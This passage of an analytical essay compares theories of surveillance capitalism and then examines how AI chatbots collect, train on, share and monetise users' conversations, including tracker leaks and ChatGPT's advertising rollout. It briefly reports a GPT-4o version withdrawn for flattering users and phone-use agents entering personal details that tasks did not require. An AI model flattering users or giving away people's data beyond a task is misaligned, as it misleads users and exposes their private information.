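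- Amazon uses records from its Kindle reading device both to suggest books and to sell advertising. Zuboff treats improving a service and selling predictions as the marks of two different kinds of capitalism, but both help Amazon make money.

Morozov also wrote that a move from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI would easily fit a theory based on profit. Alphabet has since moved partly in that direction as its cloud business has grown. The belief that Google must always pursue more behavioural surplus gave little reason to expect this.

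Morozov is less fair about Zuboff's own history. He points out that she was still praising Amazon, eBay and Apple in 2009 for giving people what they wanted on their own terms, and he attributes the gloom of her later book to her subsequent disappointment. This may explain her tone, but it doesn't count against her argument.

Morozov's appeal to the profit motive is too general to explain the shift, since Netflix also wanted profits and for years got them from subscribers. Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that surveillance-free substitutes already existed for everything Google did, and that the companies had chosen their business model because it was "wildly more profitable" (openparliament.ca, 2019). If he is right, a general desire for profit still doesn't explain why that model was so profitable.

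Arena's *Blame Profit, Absolve Technology?* questions whether profit is the main motive, since large technology companies with enormous share prices don't have to make one. It treats ambitions such as colonising space or creating artificial life as goals in themselves. That may be true of some rich companies today, but Google in 2001 had no publicly traded shares and few ways to pay its staff other than by making money.

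### Doctorow on monopoly

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, agrees with Zuboff that the companies do harm but disagrees about how. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argues that she believes too much of what advertising companies tell their customers. A company that sells advertisements has an incentive to exaggerate how well it can predict and change behaviour.

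Doctorow thinks most of this supposed mind control has more ordinary explanations. Targeting finds people who already wanted a product. Google influences what people believe because they rarely look past its first few results, and people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Regulators let the companies gain much of this power by buying competitors and promising start-ups. Google bought YouTube and DoubleClick, and Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. With few rivals, they could collect data without losing many users and spend some of their profits lobbying against privacy laws. On this account, companies could collect too much data even if it were not very effective at influencing people.

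Research on advertising prices supports Doctorow here, because browsing history added little to the price of ads for most publishers. The UK regulator's findings on Cambridge Analytica also suggest that the ability to infer people's thoughts from their data was less important.

Monopoly does not explain the rest of the data trade nearly as well. Many companies receive bid requests in real-time bidding, and competition gives them more reason to collect records. A bidder who knows less about Ana than its rivals will lose the auction or pay too much. Data brokers also compete, and they were in business long before Google. Doctorow can reply that dominant companies run the main exchanges and helped to keep the law weak for everyone. This is a reasonable answer for the exchanges, but it makes his explanation depend heavily on politics. He has since moved further toward a political explanation.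 Morozov (2026), in *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*, reports that Doctorow has adopted a theory of "political capitalism", in which businesses profit through their influence over the state, and has applied it to the retreat of competition law.

### Turner's case against "co-optation"

Zuboff, Morozov and Doctorow say little about the hippies. When Sun asked Turner how the libertarian right had co-opted an anti-authoritarian culture, he rejected the premise. Brand had never built a world outside commerce that business could take over. He modelled the *Whole Earth Catalog* on the catalogue of L.L. Bean, a mail-order clothing company. He and his friend Paul Hawken, who founded a garden-supply business, thought business was by far the best way to change society. Turner said the New Communalists in general wanted the right products and hoped to build communities around consuming them.

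So they had no principle to give up. By the time of *Wired*, Brand and several people who helped start the magazine were advising Royal Dutch Shell through a consultancy, the Global Business Network. Turner calls the belief in an innocent beginning the "Bambi Syndrome", after the film in which all is well until hunters kill Bambi's mother.

Turner found the same mixture at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert where money is officially banned. Technology workers form teams there, build something elaborate and take it apart again. He compares this to church in a factory town, where the seating followed the workplace hierarchy. He told Sun that Google closed the whole company in 1999 so that its staff could go. A year later Google was selling advertisements through AdWords, and its staff could still go to the festival.

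Turner's evidence about Brand's circle is strong, but enthusiasm for business could have led to many kinds of business. L.L. Bean sold boots, Brand sold catalogues and The WELL charged its members, and none of them needed to track people to make money. Google's founders, who opposed advertising in 1998, were computer scientists not particularly influenced by the communes. Turner also makes the culture sound more united than it was. Some of the people Barbrook and Cameron described hoped that free giving would replace large corporations, and they could fairly say that business had taken over something they helped to build. Turner's history helps explain why so few people inside the industry objected, but he does not claim that it explains why the industry chose personal data.

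### O'Reilly and Wu on slowing growth

In his lecture *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (O'Reilly, 2026), the computer-book publisher Tim O'Reilly blames shareholder capitalism, monopoly ambitions and hype for Silicon Valley's move from customer-centred innovation to extraction. O'Reilly saw the commercial web from its beginning. In 1993 his company launched GNN, which he calls the first web portal and the first site to carry advertising.

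He had set out the mechanism two years earlier. An economic rent is income above what a company could earn in a competitive market. O’Reilly (2024), in *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents*, distinguishes rents that a company earns by creating something new, which also benefit its users and suppliers, from rents that it collects because nobody can avoid it. He thinks successful companies pass from one to the other in stages:

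1. While a market is growing, a company can increase its profits by attracting new users with a better service.
2. The market fills up, but the company's share price still assumes rapid growth.
3. Its managers and staff, who hold share options, lose a great deal of money if growth slows.
4. The company therefore takes more from the users and suppliers it already has, who by now find it hard to leave.

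The share of American adults online rose from about 60 percent in 2000 to nearly 80 percent in 2011, then levelled off at 83 percent in 2013 and 2014. O'Reilly finds that Google made its advertisements more prominent, and harder to tell from ordinary results, from about 2011. Amazon started later but went further, with advertisements making up sixteen of the first twenty products on a typical search page. In research at University College London, O'Reilly and his colleagues found that the most-clicked advertised products cost 17 percent more, and ranked 33 percent lower by Amazon's own measures, than the best unpaid results.

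The dates fit Facebook quite well too. It went public in May 2012 and greatly expanded its use of outside data for advertising over the next two years. But its worldwide membership was still growing quickly, so only its richest markets were close to full. The dates do not fit Google's original turn to advertising, because in 2000 most people were not yet online. O'Reilly's mechanism explains why companies pressed harder after 2011, but Zuboff's better explains how Google's advertising business began.

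O'Reilly also disagrees with Zuboff about what the companies control. He says the scarce resource is people's attention, not their data. Amazon's sixteen advertisements support him, because a shop can choose such advertisements from the search term alone. That means his theory predicts more advertising and worse results, but it does not by itself predict more tracking.

His account of finance has a similar gap, because investors demand growth but do not much mind where it comes from. When a company sells shares, its owners can cash in decades of expected profits at once, which he calls "supermoney". In O'Reilly Media's *Supermoney*, he argues that too many founders therefore care most about "the exit", the sale or share offering that makes them rich. According to a Taiwanese news report on the lecture, 商傳媒's *曾引領創新的矽谷為何走樣？* (2026), he gives early 2021 market values of about $600 for each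 dollar of annual profit at Tesla, $67 at Amazon and $34 at Google. If high expectations alone drove companies to collect data, Tesla should have been the worst offender.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University who advised President Biden on competition, gives more weight to the law. In *The Age of Extraction* (2025), he argues that platforms first attract buyers, sellers and users by serving them well, then use their position to take a growing share of the money, data and attention that pass through them. Weak enforcement of competition law let platforms buy potential rivals before those rivals could offer users an alternative. Doctorow calls the resulting decline "enshittification".

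In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov doubts that a theory of toll-collecting can describe companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, which spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development. O'Reilly partly agrees, citing Amazon's cloud computing business as a real innovation from the same years. A company can invent new products in one division and extract more from its customers in another, so research spending does not refute O'Reilly or Wu, though it does make "extraction" a poor description of a whole company.

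### Crain on the privacy rules of the 1990s

These explanations assume that companies were free to track people. Matthew Crain, a media scholar, argues in *Profit over Privacy* that the US government chose to allow this in the 1990s and could have chosen otherwise. The Clinton administration wanted the private sector to build the commercial internet. In its 1997 plan for electronic commerce, it said that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions and that it preferred companies to regulate their own handling of personal data.

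This let advertising networks follow people across websites for free and without asking, so they could promise advertisers more than a magazine could. Investors in the dot-com boom funded their growth, and by the time the public noticed the tracking, a large industry was ready to defend it. Browser makers ignored the technical standard that would have blocked third-party cookies by default, and no law required them to follow it.

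Crain's best evidence is how close the United States came to a different result. Congress could protect privacy when it wanted to. It passed a law to protect children's data online in 1998 and added privacy rules for banks in 1999. In May 2000 the FTC asked for a general law on online privacy, but Congress did not pass one, and the agency's new chairman dropped the request in 2001.

Critics often also cite another law of the period, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Janeway (2019) writes in *Big Tech Is Watching and Being Watched* that the law let Google and Facebook avoid accountability for what people shared. The protection helped them grow, but it concerns speech and does not authorize tracking, and a social network that charged its members would need it just as much.

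Europe is a serious problem for Crain's explanation. The European Union adopted a general data protection law in 1995, yet advertisers could still track most of the European users in Laub and colleagues' 2016 data. A defender of Crain could reply that European regulators rarely enforced the law and could impose only small fines, and that American companies had already brought a fully developed business model to Europe by the time the rules became stricter in 2018. This reply is plausible, but it makes enforcement the deciding factor. A strict law that was rarely enforced might not have prevented the same outcome in the United States.

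### Levine and Lepore on older surveillance

In *Surveillance Valley* (2018), the investigative journalist Yasha Levine argues that the Pentagon built computer networks for surveillance and that Silicon Valley inherited this purpose along with the technology. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the moment when the internet went wrong. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, while also funding efforts to study and predict rebellion in Vietnam. In 1975, NBC News reported that the Army had used the network to move files on American protesters. Levine traces such ties into the present, including Google's 2004 purchase of a mapping company that the CIA's investment fund had backed and whose software became Google Earth.

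Government money mattered. Karpf's *The Three Types of Money Behind Silicon Valley's Rise to Dominance* lists government contracts, product sales and financial speculation as the sources of the industry's wealth. But Pentagon funding does not determine a network's purpose. The ARPANET's managers mainly wanted universities to share expensive computers. The National Science Foundation later ran the internet's main backbone and barred most commercial traffic from it until the early 1990s. The government therefore kept advertisers out while it was in charge, and a private company invented the cookie.

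Levine has stronger evidence that government and corporate surveillance came to help each other. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was using Google's cookies to identify targets. Morozov notes that Zuboff herself gives the state a role, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Pentagon wanted the capabilities Google was developing. This helps explain why Washington did not restrain the companies, but it is not evidence that the state designed their business.

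The historian Jill Lepore tells a longer story in which politics and marketing matter as much as defence. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) is named after a term she introduced in *The New Yorker* in 2024 for the digital systems that political strategists and companies use to organise and automate public debate. She had already written a history of an early attempt at such a system, the Simulmatics Corporation, which social scientists and an advertising man founded in 1959. The company used more than 100,000 old opinion-poll interviews to sort American voters into 480 types, then advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign on how each type would respond to an issue. It later worked for the Pentagon in Vietnam and went bankrupt in 1970.

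Simulmatics shows that businesses wanted to predict people's behavior from stored records well before computers were networked. This weakens Zuboff's claim that Google discovered something new in 2001. It also weakens Levine's account, because the company sold its forecasts to politicians before it sold them to the military. But Simulmatics failed, partly because it had too little data, and Lepore doubts that its predictions were worth much. The web later supplied the records that such businesses had lacked.

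### Wikipedia and Craigslist

Wikipedia and Craigslist used the same government-funded network as Google and operated under the same privacy laws. Section 230 protected both sites, and both survived the dot-com crash. Neither came to depend on targeted advertising, so the network's military origins, weak privacy law, Section 230 and the crash did not force popular services to track people.

Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project of Bomis, a web company that sold advertising. In 2002 many of the volunteers on its Spanish edition left to start a rival encyclopaedia, partly because they feared Wikipedia would carry advertisements. Its free licence let them take the articles with them. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales promised not to sell advertising, and in 2003 he handed the site to a non-profit foundation funded mainly by donations. Facebook's users also supplied its content,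 but they could never threaten its founder in the same way because they could not take their friends and photographs to a competitor.

Wikipedia also has a dominant position in its field and an enormous audience, but it has not used them to collect rents. O'Reilly's mechanism can explain that, since the foundation has no shareholders or share options. Doctorow's emphasis on monopoly needs the same addition, because market power is dangerous mostly when the owners want to make money from it.

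Craigslist is a harder case because it is a profitable company. eBay bought 28 percent of it in 2004 and later sued when Newmark and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, tried to keep eBay from ever gaining control. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down part of their defence and held that directors of a for-profit company could not openly refuse to pursue value for its shareholders. Although the ruling partly favoured eBay, Newmark and Buckmaster still controlled the company as majority shareholders, so they carried on as before. eBay sold its stake back in 2015.

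Control alone does not explain the difference, since Zuckerberg and Google's founders also kept most of the voting power. But they had sold shares to the public and paid thousands of employees partly in stock. Cost also matters, because Craigslist has only a few dozen employees and volunteers write Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation raised about $185 million in the year to June 2024, less than Alphabet takes in every five hours. Text and classified advertisements are cheap to host, so the survival of these two sites is not evidence that YouTube could have run on donations.

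### Apple and Microsoft

Monopoly, impatient investors and weak privacy rules are not enough, even together, to produce a company that depends on targeted advertising. Microsoft had shareholders who expected growth and faced the same privacy laws as Google, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld a ruling that it had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems. Yet it made its money by selling software. The counterculture is not a sufficient explanation either. It shaped Apple, whose co-founder Steve Jobs came out of the Californian counterculture, at least as much as it shaped Google, but Apple made its money by selling devices.

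Microsoft and Apple did both engage in what O'Reilly calls extraction. In Voices in AI's *Episode 51*, he recalls how Microsoft took over the software industry and squeezed out the companies that had grown up around it, until they left for the internet. Apple charges app developers up to 30 percent of what their customers pay. Market power seems to explain why a company takes more than it could in a competitive market, but whether it takes money or data depends largely on who was already paying it.

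Apple and Microsoft also count against Zuboff's claim that surveillance capitalism has become dominant, since both are worth far more than Meta. But neither company stayed out of advertising on principle. Microsoft bought the advertising company aQuantive for $6.3 billion in 2007 and wrote off nearly all of it five years later. Court documents show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mostly to remain the default search engine on its devices. That was roughly 5 percent of Apple's revenue but a much larger share of its profit, because the payment cost Apple almost nothing to earn. Newman (2026) finds that Apple increasingly sells its users' attention to advertisers as well. A company with another source of income can do without targeted advertising but may still want the revenue.

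### China's platforms

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, Alibaba its largest shopping sites, and ByteDance the video app Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. None of them grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and the Chinese government never promised its citizens a network free from the state. Yet all three came to record what people do and sell businesses the chance to reach them. Sales on a Chinese shopping platform fell steeply without tracking, which suggests that the records are at least as useful there. The business of personal data can therefore arise without the Californian Ideology or the Clinton administration's privacy rules.

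The Chinese companies' ties to the United States weaken this comparison. Baidu's co-founder Robin Li had worked on search engines in California, and the company sold its shares in New York in 2005. Yahoo paid $1 billion for about 40 percent of Alibaba the same year. Chinese founders may have copied an American business model, and American investors certainly paid for part of it. The comparison therefore does not rule out O'Reilly's explanation. It also does not rule out a broader version of Crain's, because China had no comprehensive data protection law until 2021.

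China also shows that a government can watch people through commercial platforms without having built the original network for that purpose. Chinese law requires these platforms to identify their users and to help the security services. Levine is right that states seek commercial records, but the Pentagon's early plans are not needed to explain why.

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, shows that a company can hold a great deal of personal data without relying mainly on advertising. More than a billion people use WeChat to talk, shop and pay, so Tencent has a fuller record of their lives than Google or Facebook had when they turned to targeted advertising. Yet in 2024 less than a fifth of Tencent's revenue came from advertising, and most of the rest came from games, subscriptions, payments and services for businesses.

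## What AI products record about their users and how the records are used

By August 2025 OpenAI had about 700 million users, and it normally kept their conversations until they deleted them. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT only in February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Like Tencent, it held very personal records but made its money in other ways. Selling advertisements is only one reason an AI company would want such records.

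### One message to ChatGPT

Suppose Ana's knee has started to hurt, and she asks the free version of ChatGPT whether she can keep running, mentioning that she had an operation on the knee two years ago. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company receives besides her question. OpenAI gets her name, contact details and date of birth from her account. Her phone sends its device identifiers and IP address, which OpenAI uses to work out roughly where she is. If she connects her address book, OpenAI also uploads information about people who may never have used ChatGPT.

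OpenAI monitors chats for misuse. Its staff and contractors can read them to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or improve its models. Ana can refuse only the use of her chats to improve models. OpenAI also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use, but Ana can hardly get a useful answer about her knee without entering such information.

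ChatGPT may then keep a note that Ana is a runner with a bad knee. This is an example of assistant memory, which is information an AI product keeps from past conversations and uses in later ones. The software stores such notes outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the model's input before it answers. If Ana asks about holidays a month later, ChatGPT might suggest somewhere flat. The model itself has not changed, and Ana can delete the note.

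Training is much harder to undo, because it changes the numbers the model uses to answer everyone. OpenAI says it reduces the personal information in chats before training on them. If Ana later opts out, her choice covers only new conversations.

OpenAI also shares some information with other companies. Hosting and analytics providers have to follow OpenAI's instructions. Certain marketing partners, which help OpenAI advertise its own products elsewhere, do not work under those terms and receive what it calls "limited information". Since April 2026 the policy has stated that advertisers may also tell OpenAI what people bought from them. OpenAI uses personal data to choose advertisements for people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, though it says it does not share their conversations with advertisers.

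| Stage | What happens by default | What Ana can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sending | OpenAI receives the text, account details, device data and rough location | Precise location and contacts, which she has to switch on herself |
| Storage | OpenAI keeps the chat until she deletes it | Long storage, by using a temporary chat, which OpenAI normally deletes within 30 days |
| Review | Software and sometimes people check for abuse | Only human review for improving models |
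| Memory | On | All memory, or single notes |
| Training | On | Training on future chats |
| Marketing partners | OpenAI shares limited information | Some of this sharing, in her settings |
| Deletion | OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days | Nothing; OpenAI can keep copies for legal or safety reasons, or if it has already removed her identity for training |

A court can also order the company to keep deleted chats, as one did for several months in 2025.

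### Four ways to profit without advertisements

AI companies use people's words and behaviour in four main ways, and each can bring in money even if nobody sees an advertisement.

*Training on public posts and licensed archives.* Models first learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Companies initially took most of this text without paying, but they have since begun to buy licences. Reddit, a discussion site, told investors in early 2024 that it had signed licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. According to press reports, Google's contract was worth about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed its own deal with Reddit that May.

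Reddit comes closer to "reselling social data" than Meta or the data brokers do, because its posts are social and buyers receive the posts themselves. The posts were already public and most users wrote under pseudonyms, but users wrote for one another and generally get no share of the fees. Meta and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have less need for such deals because they can train on public posts from their own social networks.

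*Training on users' own chats.* A company can use its users' chats to find out what people ask for and where its model fails, then sell the improved model to businesses. OpenAI leaves business customers' chats out of training by default. A hospital with a business account could therefore benefit from Ana's question about her knee while its staff's questions stay out of the training data.

AI products use what they record to personalise answers. An assistant with a record of Ana's operation is more useful to her, and she would have to explain everything again if she switched to a competitor, so she has a reason to keep subscribing. The lock-in is weaker than Facebook's because she can ask the assistant to list what it has stored about her and paste the list into another one, whereas she can't move her Facebook friends to another network that way.

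*Learning from ratings and behaviour.* AI products can learn from what users do after an answer, such as giving it a thumbs-down, asking for another version or leaving. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the software that chose between a fast model and a slower, more expensive one learned partly from when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Learning which questions the fast model can handle can reduce the inference cost, which is what the company spends on computing to produce answers. That saving is worth as much to a business that sells subscriptions as to one that sells advertisements.

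### What the companies' terms allow

The fullest comparison of the terms is a Stanford study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and recorded by hand what each allowed. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies did not mention AI training.

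The researchers also found that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, and that all six seemed to keep some chat data indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Important terms were often not in the main privacy policy, and the researchers had to read six documents to find out what OpenAI did with chats.

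A policy sets out what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. The study therefore can't establish how many chats go into a model. It is also inconsistent about Google, reporting no clear way to refuse training in its text but listing one in its summary table. Google's users can refuse by turning off the setting that saves their activity.

The table below uses the newer terms from OpenAI and Anthropic (2025). The entries for Google and Meta come mostly from the Stanford study, and those for xAI come from the company's consumer terms.

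| Company | Trains on consumer chats by default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Setting, or a temporary chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Setting | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
| Google | Yes | Turn off saved activity | 18 months unless changed; three years if a person has reviewed them |
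| Meta | Yes | No clear route in its US terms | As long as it needs them |
| xAI | Yes | Setting, or a private chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

Until 2025, Anthropic was the exception, training on ordinary consumer chats only if users had opted in. That August, it announced that it would ask all consumer users to choose whether it could train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to answer a pop-up, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

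Anthropic presented training on users' chats as a choice, whereas the law firm Goldfarb warned in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that training was on by default and users would have to opt out. Both descriptions are accurate, because the pop-up let users refuse, but its training switch was already on, in small print below a large "Accept" button. Anyone who clicked the button without reading agreed to training and to five years of storage. Refusing does not exclude all chats, because Anthropic also lists those that users submit as feedback, or that it flags for breaking its rules, among its training data.

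All five companies ended up with much the same default, though they earn their money differently. Meta relies on advertising, while Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models, so advertising cannot explain the default they share. The clearest division is between consumers and businesses. King and colleagues object that business customers get privacy by default, while consumers have to seek it out or cannot have it. This is probably because business customers negotiate contracts and can take large sums elsewhere.

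### Trackers on chatbot pages

An AI company's terms with its users do not show what data other companies receive. For *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues investigated this at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They tested the websites of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, and the Android apps of the eight that had one.

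*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes how researchers tested the chatbots in Spain in May 2026. They posed as someone asking about a medical condition and recorded which outside servers the browser or phone contacted. They repeated this with cookies accepted, refused or ignored, with guest, free and paid accounts, and with shared and unshared chats. They ran each combination once because early trials had given the same results every time.

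All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on something from the conversation itself, such as its web address, its title, a prompt or a screenshot.

A chatbot can reveal the subject of a user's conversation to an outside tracking company without anybody at the AI company intending it. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in the browser in *Penny for Your Prompts*. Ordinary tracking code, like Meta's Pixel, reports the address and title of the page it is on. On a news site, the title is a headline. A chatbot gives every conversation its own page and writes a title that summarises it, so the same code might report "Running after knee surgery".

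After the IMDEA researchers refused cookies, 80.8 percent of the third-party services stayed active. That count includes tools for finding software errors and running help desks, and it treats Google's own analytics as a third party even on Google's chatbot, so it does not show that four-fifths of the leaks continued. A more useful figure is that trackers at four of the nine services kept collecting data after a refusal, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, a German summary of the paper. The IMDEA researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, so subscribers cannot assume that paying protects them from trackers.

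How serious a leak is depends on what the recipient can do with the leaked information. Anyone with the address of a Grok conversation could read the conversation unless the user had changed a setting, and Grok sent these addresses to Meta and TikTok when users accepted cookies. When someone shared a Grok chat, TikTok could also receive a screenshot and some of the text. Chats on Perplexity, an AI search service, were also public if the user had no account. On ChatGPT and Claude, only the account holder could open a chat unless she had shared it, so the address revealed much less.

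The researchers had presented early results in May on a website called LeakyLM, where they acknowledged that they had no evidence of trackers reading any conversations. The blogger ndurner, in a piece also titled *LeakyLM*, criticised them for framing the risk more dramatically than their strongest evidence supported, since only Grok and some Perplexity links could have exposed the content of a chat. The criticism is fair about the reading of whole chats, but a title alone can reveal a diagnosis, and the researchers recorded ChatGPT sending chat titles to Google Analytics for logged-in free users, even those who had refused cookies.

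The study by Bekos and colleagues suggests that smaller services are often worse. They tested 42 chatbots from the eastern United States in May 2026, and 21 sent conversation titles to trackers. Nine sent the user's exact words. Some health chatbots passed on prompts about anxiety, and a service called AI Lawyer sent the title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, eight sent the conversation data and the user's email address to the same company, which could then link them. The researchers accepted every cookie banner, so their results apply to users who do the same.

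ChatGPT and Grok no longer had these trackers by the last part of that study, so OpenAI's statement that it does not share chat content for marketing or advertising may be true now. The statement is harder to reconcile with the May 2026 tests, in which Bekos and colleagues found ChatGPT sending titles to Meta.

Claude carries no advertisements, but LeakyLM found that Anthropic's servers were set up to forward data about users who accepted cookies to eleven outside services, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. The data included email addresses and the web addresses of chats, but not chat titles, which Anthropic had blocked. Anthropic probably set this up because it buys advertisements and wants to know which ones bring in customers. A company that earns its money from subscriptions can therefore still supply the advertising industry with behavioural records in order to find subscribers.

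### Shopping records, contacts and microphones

Meta now uses records it first collected for advertising in its AI product. In June 2026 it announced that it would use information from other businesses about people's activity to personalise their feeds and Meta AI's answers. The change was to start in July in the United States and several other countries. Meta AI could then use the record of the running shoes in Ana's basket, for example, when she asks how to train for a race.

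Users can turn off this personalisation, but that does not stop shops from sending the records or Meta from keeping them, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*. Meta says it is collecting nothing new, which may well be true. The change still matters because Meta now has more uses for each record, and each new use gives it more reason to keep the record. Gangwar also expects Meta to train AI on the data because its terms allow it to improve its "services". That wording permits training but is weak evidence that Meta plans it.

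Meta's Muse app, a personal agent that advises people on subjects such as health, money and relationships, had passed 5 million downloads by the start of October. *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays a *Wired* report that security researchers had extracted some of the app's instructions, including what appeared to be an instruction to create pages about the people in a user's life. A user's sister could therefore have a page in Muse without ever using the app. The address books that Facebook once imported held little more than names and numbers, but Muse could add what a user says about each person. It is unclear from the instructions whether Meta uses those pages for anything except helping the user.

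Agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, need access to more of a person's life. OpenAI's policy covers data from connected services and, depending on the user's settings, from its in-app browser. Agents also give information away. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested five leading models on 300 harmless tasks in ten mock apps that recorded everything the agents typed. Their most persistent fault was filling in optional personal details that the task did not require. An agent booking a physiotherapist for Ana, for example, might give her date of birth just because the form had a space for it.

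Wearable devices can record people who have not agreed to it. At its Connect event in September 2026, Meta presented devices that let its AI listen continuously to the wearer's daily life. To reassure buyers, it described a system called Private Processing, which handles recordings inside sealed "confidential virtual machines" that Meta says even it cannot look into (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted*). If the system works as described, it is a much stronger protection than a privacy policy, because Meta could not later decide to use the recordings. It would not stop the devices from recording people near the wearer without their agreement.

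### Why chats differ from social media

People usually write on social media for an audience and leave out what they don't want it to know. A chat has no visible audience, and more detailed questions get more specific answers, so people have good reason to explain themselves. In an example from King and colleagues, a record might show that a person has HIV, whereas a conversation might also reveal that he caught it by injecting drugs.

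People also seem to reveal more as a conversation goes on. *Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of chats that users had shared by link, found that 60 percent of the private details in longer conversations came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that users gradually lose awareness of privacy, but users may simply bring up personal details last. The analysis also covers only chats that people were willing to share, so unshared chats may well contain more private details.

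Chat records can also improve the product. Google used clicks to improve its search results, but a click shows only which page someone preferred. A conversation can be much more instructive because it can contain a clear statement of a problem, a failed answer, a correction and a solution that worked.

This makes chats a difficult case for Zuboff's theory, because she does not object to companies using records to improve a service. By that standard, training on Ana's chat is harmless, but Ana may not want details of her operation in a training set even if they improve the next model. An AI company can almost always claim that a record improves its product, so the distinction Zuboff drew for search engines gives users little protection here.

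### How much chats improve models

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that training on people's conversations improves ChatGPT, but does not quantify the improvement.

Early research by OpenAI suggests that a small amount of such data can be very valuable. In 2022 the company trained versions of its GPT-3 model on human feedback. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those of the original with 175 billion. The training used fewer than 100,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. But paid workers wrote the example answers and ranked the model's attempts, so the experiment shows the combined value of real prompts and expert labour, not the value of either alone.

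Records of what users do can directly improve a narrow product. Cursor, a code editor that suggests the next edit as a programmer types, reported in September 2025 that it had trained a model on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Withholding the least promising suggestions would explain some of that rise, though programmers may appreciate that too. Accepting an edit is an unusually clear signal, because the programmer is about to run the code. A thumbs-up for advice about a knee shows that Ana liked the answer, but not that it was right. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model flattered people, and the company said training on users' ratings was a probable cause.

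Anthropic's history is evidence that a company can train competitive models without most consumer chats. Its models competed with OpenAI's for more than two years while it trained on ordinary chats only with users' permission. It also used the public web, licensed data and material that its own models wrote. Companies can also train models without users, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. But Anthropic later changed its policy, so its managers presumably expected the chats to be worth some bad publicity.

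By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If tens of thousands of prompts can transform a model, a company could get them from volunteers or pay for them, without collecting from everyone who overlooks a setting. Collecting by default is easier to justify for rare failures, such as mistakes in a language with few speakers or late in an agent's long task, because a small group of volunteers might never run into them.

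## How advertising works inside AI assistants

OpenAI needs only a small share of its users' conversations to improve a model. Advertising gives it a use for many more, because it can show an advertisement in every suitable conversation. ChatGPT is the best assistant to study in detail because OpenAI built its advertising business from nothing in 2026 and has explained much of it to potential advertisers.

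### From last resort to Ads Manager

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort and said he didn't much like it. Growl, a marketing company's blog, documents how his view changed. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against it", and that October he told the newsletter Stratechery, "I actively like Instagram ads". In between, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had launched ads in Facebook's feed, to run its applications, much as Facebook had hired Sheryl Sandberg from Google.

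OpenAI had other working sources of revenue, so advertising was not literally a last resort. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its subscribers at 35 million. But hundreds of millions of other users paid nothing, and every message they sent added to OpenAI's inference cost.

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. In February it began testing them with American adults on the free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The first advertisers included Target and Ford. According to AdExchanger, they had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views. OpenAI lowered the minimum to $50,000 in April and removed it in May, when it opened a self-service site called Ads Manager (PPC Land, 2026).

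| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|
| 9 February | First advertisements, in the United States, sold by the thousand views |
| April | First sales by the click |
| 5 May | Ads Manager, click bidding for its users and tools for measuring purchases |
| By 11 August | Advertisements in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 16 September | A test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that speak for an advertiser |
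| 5 October | Picture advertisements while ChatGPT generates an image |

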